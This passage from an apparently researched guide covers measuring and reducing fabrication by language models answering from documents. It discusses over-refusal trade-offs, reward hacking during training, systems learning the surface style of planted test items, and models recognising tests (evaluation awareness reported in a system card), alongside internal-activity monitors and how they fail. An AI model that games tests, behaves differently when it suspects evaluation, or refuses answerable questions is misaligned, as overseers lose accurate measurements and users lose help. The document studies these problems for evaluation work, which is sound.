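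| | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With retrieved passages | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| With no passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval measures faithfulness as the absence of claims that contradict the supplied text. When no text is supplied, an answer has nothing to contradict, so its score is close to perfect. Tests that supply a document have the same weakness. The invented 12 per cent fall in accidents would pass because nothing in the Mill Street report contradicts it.

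Some of the answers without passages may also have deserved their high scores. The model was instructed to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the passages didn't contain the answer, and such a refusal is faithful but not very relevant to the question. Bal and Puhan, however, describe the answers as coherent but generic, and don't report how many were refusals. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and scored them.

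A tester can check whether the scorer measures support by running it on a few confident answers with an empty document. If the answers score well, the scorer is measuring contradiction instead.

### Counting sound inference as invention

A judge can also be too strict. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, had a language model write clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. They then scored the same notes in three ways:

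| Scorer | Share of claims counted as hallucinated |
| --- | --- |
| Judge model that required explicit statements | 35.2% |
| Judge model that allowed reasonable medical inference | 9.1% |
| Human annotators | 10.4% |

The strict judge rejected many claims that a doctor would accept, because its rule treats ordinary clinical inferences the same way as fabrications. Suppose a patient reports burning pain in the upper abdomen, takes antacids, and denies any family history. The rule would reject a note that lists a peptic ulcer as the likely diagnosis, which is a reasonable inference, as well as one that mentions a family history of diabetes, which is made up.

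The lenient judge's 9.1% is close to the human 10.4%, but two scorers can have similar averages and still flag different claims. Vachhani and colleagues, who work for the company Augnito, gave the lenient judge both new instructions and a medical knowledge base where it could look up drug names and diagnoses, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The instructions told the judge to label a claim a hallucination only if no other verdict fit, which would lower the rate even if the notes were bad.

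How strict the scoring should be depends on the task. A diagnosis belongs in a clinical note but not in a transcript summary for a court. A tester can write a dozen examples of allowed and forbidden inferences, give them to the judge, and check its verdicts on a separate set of examples before scoring any real answers.

### Comparing paired contexts

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) proposed measuring faithfulness by asking a model the same question about two versions of a text, one with the evidence for the answer and one without it. The model should answer correctly from the first version and decline to answer from the second. With the Mill Street report, the question could be what share of respondents wanted the lane to stay, and the second version would omit the 58 per cent.

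A judge model sorts each response into correct, wrong or "I don't know". The main measures follow from these labels:

| Measure | Response with the evidence | Response without the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-answering | not considered | correct or wrong |
| Over-refusal | "I don't know" | not considered |
| Leakage from training memory | not considered | correct |
| Strict pairwise accuracy | correct | "I don't know" |

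The over-answering rate is only an upper limit on fabrication, as in Miao and colleagues' test, but in this test the leakage rate shows how many of the answers were correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open models on 3,344 pairs. They report that 35 of the models were biased toward over-answering, although their published averages show 34. Qwen3.6-27B over-answered in 28% of cases normally and in 57% when it reasoned before answering. The study included no closed models, and most of the open ones were small.

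Pairing each answerable question with an unanswerable one works better than drawing the two kinds from different sets, because one set may be harder. A model also can't score well by always answering or always refusing, since either strategy gets no pairs right.

The separate scores for the two versions of each question contain most of the information in the strict pairwise score, and they also show which kind of error a model makes. Zhang and colleagues point out that models do worse on pairs than on either version separately, but this follows from the scoring, since a pair is correct only if both versions are. Gemma 4 31B was correct on 76.5% of the full versions and declined on 77.0% of the others. If success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, it would get about 59% of the pairs right, and its actual score was 57.6%. The results for several other strong models are just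 as close.

To make the pairs, Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove or blur the evidence in many of the texts, and two postgraduates then checked the results. They started with 1,000 examples for each of two question types and kept 762 of one and 791 of the other. A tester who skips this check will probably count some correct answers as inventions because some texts still contain the evidence.

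### Errors in the detector

Detection errors matter most when fabrication is rare. In İlter's audit of AI survey papers, where the reported fabrication rate fell from 17.0% to about 0.14%, the first program had flagged 939 of 5,514 citations. İlter later traced each one and found that none was fabricated. The new audit automatically verified 652 as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the papers and were apparently scraps of tables, captions and broken lines that the first program had mistaken for citations.

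The program also missed all 13 fabricated references that the second audit found, nine of them in papers from which it had extracted no citations. The original estimate was more than 100 times too high and was based on the wrong citations.

Even a good detector has trouble at low rates. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 references are fabricated, and that a detector catches 95% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones. On average, the results would be:

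| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Real | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 246.5 | 9,753.5 | 10,000 |

Only 47.5 of the 246.5 flagged references are fabricated, or about 19%. In general, if π is the true rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate:

share of flagged items that are fabricated = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The detector would look much better on a test set in which 50 of 200 references were fabricated, because about 94% of the references it flagged would be fabricated. A developer could quote that figure honestly and still mislead someone who uses the detector on ordinary papers.

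The detector would still be useful, because someone who checks the roughly 247 flagged references by hand would find nearly all the fabrications without reading the other 9,753. But it would be wrong to report the flagged share, 2.5%, as the fabrication rate, which is 0.5%.

If nobody can check the flagged items, a tester who knows d and f can correct the rate:

estimated true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

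With the same detector, a flagged rate of 6% gives a corrected rate of (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or about 4.3%. This correction works only if d and f are the same in the new material as in the material used to measure them, and the FACTS scores suggest that they often differ.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 absent-item questions about reports like the Mill Street one, with one question per report, and finds by hand that 12 answers contain inventions. The fabrication rate is 12/200, or 6%. Another 200 questions would give a somewhat different number, so the tester should report an interval. The Wilson interval, which İlter also uses, works well for small rates:

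(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, it becomes:

(0.0696 ± 0.0343) / 1.0192

The interval is therefore about 3.5% to 10.2%. A model that scored 4% on the same number of questions could easily be no better.

If a test of 200 questions finds no inventions, the true rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions approximates this limit. The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at 1.9%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without a single invention.

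The tester also asks 200 questions that the reports do answer, and the model wrongly says that the information is missing in 14 cases. The over-refusal rate is 7%, with a 95% interval of about 4.2% to 11.4%. Compare this with two other models:

| | Inventions in 200 absent-item questions | Over-refusals in 200 answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested model | 12 (6%) | 14 (7%) |
| More cautious model | 4 (2%) | 60 (30%) |
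| Model that always refuses | 0 (0%) | 200 (100%) |

The useless model scores best if only fabrication is counted. Combining the errors into one rate doesn't help much either, because the rate depends on the mix of questions. The tester chose equal numbers of each kind, but real users might ask about something absent from the documents only 5% of the time. In 1,000 questions with that mix, the tested model would invent about 3 answers and wrongly refuse about 67. The more cautious model would invent 1 and wrongly refuse 285. Accepting about 218 more wrong refusals to avoid two invented answers might be sensible for drug doses, but would be irritating in a tool for searching council reports.

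Wrong answers to the answerable questions need a separate count. If a model wrongly gives 420 as the August bicycle count, it has neither refused nor answered a question about an absent item, so the error would not appear in either rate.

### Many questions about one document

The Wilson interval assumes that the answers are independent. This is reasonable with one question per report, but much less so with 200 questions about the same report. If a model misreads the layout or never receives the tables, it may get dozens of questions wrong for a single reason. In İlter's audit, 11 of the 13 fabricated references were in two papers, and 46 of the 50 papers had none, so the published interval of 0.08% to 0.25% is probably too narrow.

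Suppose the 200 absent-item questions cover ten reports, with 20 questions each, and the 12 inventions are spread like this:

| Inventions in the report | Number of reports |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 |

The rate is still 6%, but its standard error should now come from the variation between reports. If s is the standard deviation of the ten reports' rates and k is the number of reports, the standard error is s/√k, or about 3.3 points. The usual formula for independent answers, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives only 1.7 points. The variance (the squared standard error) is about 3.9 times as large as for independent answers, a ratio statisticians call the design effect. Dividing 200 by 3.9 gives an effective sample of about 51 questions, which widens the Wilson interval to roughly 2% to 16%. With only ten reports, even this interval is a rough estimate.

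More questions about the same reports would help very little. With m questions per report, the design effect is approximately:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ measures how similar the results are within a report, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In the example, ρ is about 0.15. Asking 100 questions about each report instead of 20 would bring the total to 1,000, but the effective sample would grow only from 51 to about 62. Asking one question about each of 200 reports would give an effective sample of 200. Repeating a question also adds little to the effective sample, because the repeated answers measure how much the model varies on that question and give little information about other questions.

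## Reducing fabrication and checking that it has fallen

A developer whose system fails a test with planted details can start with changes that take minutes, such as a new instruction, before trying ones that need a training run or access to the model's internals. Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from small or older models, and some remedies reduce fabrication partly by making the system answer less often.

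### Telling the model not to invent

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, like the caution that lowered the failure rate in Omar and colleagues' study from 66% to 44%. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested an instruction written for documents. They added invented facts to Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, condensed to fit each model's input limit. They then asked about facts in the text, conclusions that followed from them, and things the text did not mention.

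The standard prompt told the model to give the most logical answer it could infer from the story. The second prompt added that the model must reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was missing, along with the words "Don't make it up". These are the scores with the longest text each model could take:

| Model | Stated facts found, standard prompt | With the instruction | Absent items handled correctly, standard prompt | With the instruction |
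| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 72% | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 67% | 78% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 97% | 84% | 87% |

The instruction made a large difference only to GPT-5-mini. Its rate of invented answers fell by 17 points, but its rate of missing facts that were in the documents rose by 17 points. That trade is worthwhile for someone who often asks about information the documents don't contain, or for whom an invented answer is much worse than a missed fact.

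A further test scattered ten facts through the text in various patterns. When most of them were near the middle, GPT-5-mini with the instruction found none of the facts but scored 100% for faithfulness because it refused to answer, which Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call "Faithfulness Masking". With the standard prompt, it found 60% of the facts and scored 80% for faithfulness. Each of these scores seems to rest on only ten questions. In another pattern, the model found nothing under either prompt, so the instruction can't fully explain why it missed facts.

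The standard prompt also gave the model no way to report that something was missing, so some of GPT-5-mini's improvement may come from having an approved reply for that case, and the ban on inventing may have added little. A developer can check this by offering the reply without the ban. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that softer wording would cause fewer refusals and more inventions, but they did not test it.

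### Checking quotations and references

A developer can also require the model to quote the source text that supports each claim, and have a program search the source for each quotation. A model that invents a 12 per cent fall in accidents on Mill Street would have to invent a quotation too, and the program would not find it. The program should ignore differences in line breaks and quotation marks, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF.

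A check that compares answers with their source should be stricter about numbers than about wording. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a system that compares generated entries with the source by approximate matching and shows users how strong each match is. This allows for small differences in wording, but it could also hide a wrong digit. Changing 420 to 620 in "an average of 420 bicycles per weekday in February" alters one character in 50, so a typical similarity score would still be 98%.

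An exact quotation may not support the claim beside it. A model could quote the sentence about the 58 per cent of respondents and conclude that cycling rose by 58 per cent. Someone still has to compare the claim with the quotation, but that is much quicker than searching the whole document.

The strictest version lets the system answer only in quotations. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for research papers. It cannot invent a detail, but it can choose the wrong passage. The study compared its choices with those of human annotators using F1, which combines the share of the system's selected words that the annotators also chose with the share of the annotators' words that the system found. The best extractor scored 53.6 out of 100, ahead of the best large language model at 48.7. It has only 150 million parameters, so it needs little computing power.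 Its main drawback is that it can't give an answer that has to be worked out from the text. Asked how much cycling rose on Mill Street, it could quote the two counts but not calculate the 50 per cent rise.

Citations need two checks, because a document can cite a paper that doesn't exist. The first check compares each citation in the answer with the document's references, and would catch the invented Lindqvist and Osei (2020). It would miss the planted Tarnbeck and Ilvesmoor (2020), which is in the altered report. Catching that one requires the second check, a search of outside records.

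Several tools automate the second check. *CheckIfExist* (2026) looks up references in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex within seconds. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools, including CheckIfExist, on documents containing fabricated citations. The tools often gave useful early warnings, but they misread references, relied on incomplete records and gave inconsistent results. *CiteAudit* (2026) is designed to handle messy references by assigning extraction, retrieval, matching and judging to separate agents. Similar extraction errors ruined İlter's first count of fabricated citations, so a person should check any reference that fails a lookup before it is deleted.

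### Withholding the answer

A system can also check whether the passages settle the question before it answers. If they don't, it reports that it found no answer and may show the closest passages. Joren and colleagues' results suggest that a model can make this check fairly well. The check requires an extra model call and leads to some wrong refusals, which were common with Munin.

Withholding answers will improve any score that counts a refusal as a success. *SSP-Bench* (2026) uses such a score, so it also calculates how often each model answered and how often those answers were correct. The models' ranking hardly changed, which suggests that refusals had not distorted it.

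Refusals matter more in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports results on factual questions without documents:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 35.0% | 16% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 64% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73.4% | 20.9% | 5.7% | 78% |

(Sonnet 4.6's correct and declined shares are approximate because they are calculated from its net score.) Sonnet 5 declined much more often than Sonnet 4.6, so it gave fewer wrong answers but also slightly fewer correct ones. It was somewhat selective about when to decline, since a larger share of the answers it did give were correct. Mythos 5 made even fewer errors and rarely declined. The wrong-answer column alone doesn't show this difference in how often the models declined.

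### Favouring words from the source

Developers who run an open model can adjust the token scores from which it calculates probabilities. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, add a boost Δ to the score l(w) of any token w that occurs in the source:

new score = l(w) + Δ, if w occurs in the source

new score = l(w), otherwise

They tried three versions of the boost:

- Fixed: Δ = δ
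- Adjusted to the document: Δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D
- Adjusted to each token: the second version multiplied by r(w)

D measures how much the document changes the model's next-token probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for the largest possible change. The factor r(w) averages 1 and is larger for tokens that receive more of the model's attention and are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

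A boost of Δ multiplies a token's odds against an unboosted token by e^Δ. Suppose the correct August count is 630, and a model gives it a 40% chance and gives 580, which isn't in the report, a 60% chance. If each number is a single token, a boost of 1 raises the chance of 630 to about 64%. But 420 is also in the report and would get the same boost, so the method does little to prevent moved numbers. It might also make absent-item questions harder, because the words of a refusal often don't occur in the source while plausible wrong numbers do.

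Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three annotators rated its outputs 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 4.03 and 3.82 for two similar methods. The main results don't include ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much the method improves on it.

The boost did badly when the source contradicted training memory. On questions with altered answers, Llama 3 8B was correct 32% to 35% of the time with the boost and 86.5% with ADACAD, a rival method that counteracts training memory more directly. When the source and training memory agreed, the boost did better, with about 73% correct compared with 48% for ADACAD. A developer who tested the boost only with changed facts would therefore reject it, even though they might have adopted it after testing only summaries.

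The calculations take little extra compute, but the method needs the token scores, so it won't work with a service that returns only text.

### Monitoring internal activity

Another option is to leave the answer alone and raise an alarm when the model's internal activity looks wrong. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, represent the answer as a vector a, by averaging the model's internal states over the answer's most distinctive tokens. A separate program represents the retrieved text as a vector d. The monitor calculates the distance between them:

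distance = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d))

Σ describes how the difference a − d usually varies, so the formula gives more weight to unusual differences. The monitor flags an answer if the distance exceeds a threshold set on 200 examples. With Llama 3 8B and medical questions, its area under the curve for separating faithful from unfaithful answers was 0.942. GPT-4o scored 0.948 as a judge but took about 5.3 seconds per answer, compared with 0.77 milliseconds for the monitor.

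Yu and colleagues made most of the test errors by replacing the retrieved text with contradictory text, rather than using errors the model had invented itself, so the monitor may have learned to spot a mismatched document. It did worse when the document was on the right subject but only partly supported the answer, scoring 0.82 to 0.86 on one dataset. Fabricated details often arise in this situation. In one example, the text reported only that researchers evaluated a therapy in 100 patients, and the answer was that the therapy reduces mortality. The monitor rejected this answer, and Yu and colleagues counted the rejection as a false alarm, although the text clearly does not support the claim.

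*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) gives more reason for doubt. It tested 22 detectors, most of which read a model's internal activity, on six datasets. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the errors, comparing the words of the wrong and correct answers gave a score of 0.98 without looking inside any model. On RAGTruth, which contains errors that models made while answering from documents, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57, which is close to chance. The tests did not include LatentAudit, but they included SAPLMA and INSIDE, which had scored 0.88 and 0.91 in LatentAudit's comparison.

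Natural errors can sometimes be detected. Two trained detectors reached about 0.91 on another dataset of freely written answers, and Sun and colleagues' detector also did clearly better than chance. Anyone who wants to use a monitor should first try it on errors their own system has made. A monitor needs an open model, and LatentAudit's results cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Penalising unsupported reasoning

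Training is the most expensive remedy. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each question, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If only the final answer counts, training can reward a correct answer that the model reached through invented steps. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, avoid this by having a second model check each sentence of the reasoning against the document:

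| Final answer | Reasoning sentence | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Any | −1 |
| Correct | Unsupported | −1 |
| Correct | Supported | 1, minus penalties for repetition |

The penalties exist because models learned to earn rewards by adding true but useless sentences. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the program also cuts the reasoning off there and has the model continue from the supported part. Training then favours whichever continuation did better.

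The table shows the share of final answers that a judge model considered faithful, averaged over five sets of questions:

| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Reward for each step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

Rewarding only the answer made both Qwen models less faithful. It improved the DeepSeek model's answers but made unsupported reasoning more common in that model. With step-by-step rewards, the share of unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5% on news questions it answered correctly.

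The gain for Qwen3-1.7B was only 1.3 points, and the study did not test larger models. Training Qwen3-1.7B took about 29 hours of processor time, less than the 36 hours for answer-only rewards, because the model wrote shorter responses. Training a frontier model would take far more processor time.

Every question had an answer in the document, and the reward gave no credit for saying that information was missing. The method might therefore make reasoning more faithful without helping on questions about details the document doesn't contain, and could conceivably make a model less willing to decline to answer them. A planted test would show whether it has that effect.

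### Repeating the planted test

After any of these changes, the developer should run both the old and new systems on the same spare planted items, because these might happen to be easier than the earlier ones. The documents, control versions, judge model and settings should be identical for both systems, and the people scoring the answers shouldn't know which system wrote them.

Suppose a council uses a model to search street inspection reports for defects. The developer adds a strict instruction not to invent, then runs both systems on 200 absent-item questions and 200 answerable ones, each about a different report:

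| Error | Old system | New system | Corrected by the change | Caused by the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | 12 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Over-refusal | 14 | 46 | 3 | 35 |

The last two columns are the paired results. For inventions, the outcome changed on 11 questions, 10 of them for the better. If the instruction made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that fabrication fell. The evidence that over-refusal rose is much stronger, with the changes split 35 to 3.

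If 300 of every 1,000 real questions ask about something the report doesn't contain, the new system would cut inventions from 18 to about 5 but raise wrong refusals from 49 to 161. It is worse at the job it was built for, because wrong refusals do more harm. An invented defect sends somebody to inspect a sound drain cover, whereas a wrong refusal leaves a broken one in the street because the council believes the report doesn't mention it.

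*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends rerunning the tests before every change to a prompt. In its experiments, additions to prompts affected formatting, citations and instruction-following in different directions. It also recommends showing a new version to 5–10% of users for 24 to 48 hours and withdrawing it if error rates rise or users become less satisfied. This trial would probably catch the wave of refusals in the example, but it is much less likely to catch fabricated details, because users tend not to notice them. The developer should therefore also check a sample of answers against their sources.

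### Learning the style of the planted items

A system can improve on new planted items without becoming more reliable if the new items resemble the old ones. In the altered Mill Street report, the false injury statistic is the only percentage with a decimal place and appears with two unusual surnames. A developer who tunes the system on many such items may train it to treat decimals and unusual names as signs of a false detail.

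To check for this, a second person can write items by a different method, without seeing the first set. The tester can also include genuine details that look like the planted ones, such as a real injury statistic that has a decimal place and is attributed to two authors. If the system also starts flagging these as doubtful, it has probably learned the style of the planted details.

*HalluPeer* includes a related check on its error detectors. The researchers trained them on errors that one model had planted in peer reviews, then tested them on errors planted by two other models. On the first of the paper's three tasks, the F1 score changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This is reassuring, but all three models followed the same instructions for writing errors, so their styles may not have differed much.

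Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only comparison suggests another check, which is to train a simple word-based classifier to tell planted sentences from genuine ones. If the classifier succeeds without any knowledge of the subject, the items contain surface clues that the system could also learn.

### Recognising the test

A model might also behave more carefully because it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's behavioural tests of Claude Sonnet 5, the model's output showed noticeable suspicion of this in about 6% of transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. The rate was significantly higher than in earlier models, and Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic reports "only modest behavioral effects" so far, but considers the trend worth watching.

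Those tests mostly concerned misconduct, so the 6% is not an estimate for questions about documents. A council report with one altered date seems much less suspicious than a staged fraud, though a report with three absurd errors might be about as suspicious.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple check that compares how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations and in real use. A higher rate in evaluations suggests that the evaluations look artificial. The report notes that a low rate proves little, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In a planted test, the scorer also has to separate useful warnings, such as "this citation may not exist", from mentions of being tested, such as "this is probably a test of whether I invent things".

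Realistic material helps make the test accurate. When Anthropic built scenarios from real coding sessions, it could not distinguish them from the originals by measuring the model's internal activity, although Sonnet 5 did somewhat better when asked directly to rate their realism. A tester can do something similar by taking a real question and document from the system's logs, with permission, and altering one detail. If the system fabricates more often with this material than with an invented report, the test with the invented report probably underestimated how often it fabricates.

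### Comparing planted and natural errors

Even a system that has not learned to game the test may improve on errors other than the ones it makes most often. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert audit that confirmed 59 cases of error in answers drawn from treatment guidelines. Wrong numerical thresholds made up 42.4% of them, errors in the strength or logic of a recommendation 23.7%, and invented attributions 10.2%. A planted test that used only fake citations would miss most of these errors.

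*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) re-examined the RAGTruth answers and found similarly subtle errors. Of 3,540 newly marked passages, 38.6% were unsupported generalisations and 25.4% were inconsistencies in numbers or logic. In one case, the source reported that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gave "100 passengers and 5 crew". The first annotators had missed all of these passages, so the sample probably contains more subtle errors than usual.

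Studies of detectors disagree about whether success with artificial errors carries over to natural ones. The detector in *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) raised no false alarms when the errors were answers swapped between questions, but on HaluEval it flagged every faithful answer. The study treats HaluEval's errors as real, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu class them as artificial, so this contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. By contrast, a *HalluPeer* detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 natural ones in real peer reviews, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector also flagged about 250 sound ones. Belikova and Rykov argue that a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, and a system's score on a planted test surely reflects both the system and the test.

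The most direct check is to compare planted-test scores with errors found in real use. In *K-FinHallu* (2026), people assessed 2,265 answers from a working financial RAG service and flagged 960 as faulty in some way. Experts examined 434 of those and confirmed 224 hallucinations, or 51.6%. Applying this share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of the 2,265 answers. The estimate assumes that the 434 were typical and that the unflagged answers contained no hallucinations, so a better audit would also examine a random sample of unflagged answers. Experts also need to confirm automatic flags. In the cardiology study, 235 of 606 flags were mistakes by the checking program.

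No published study seems to compare planted-document scores with audited errors from the same system. The closest is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. They compared these predictions with ones based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

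Difficult prompts, like planted items, are chosen to provoke failure, so this is a reason not to assume that a lower rate of fabrication on planted items means a lower rate in real use. The evidence is only indirect, because Williams and colleagues studied disallowed content and deceptive behaviour, and excluded conversations with attached files. The simulation also underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21, and for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

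A developer could make this comparison for documents by running the planted test on several versions of a system, auditing a random sample of real answers from each, and checking whether the two rates rise and fall together. The audits would need to be large if errors are rare. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 answers per version, while a fall from 22% to 15% requires about 500. The confirmed errors can also guide the next set of planted items. After an audit like the cardiology one, a tester would plant more altered thresholds and fewer fake citations.
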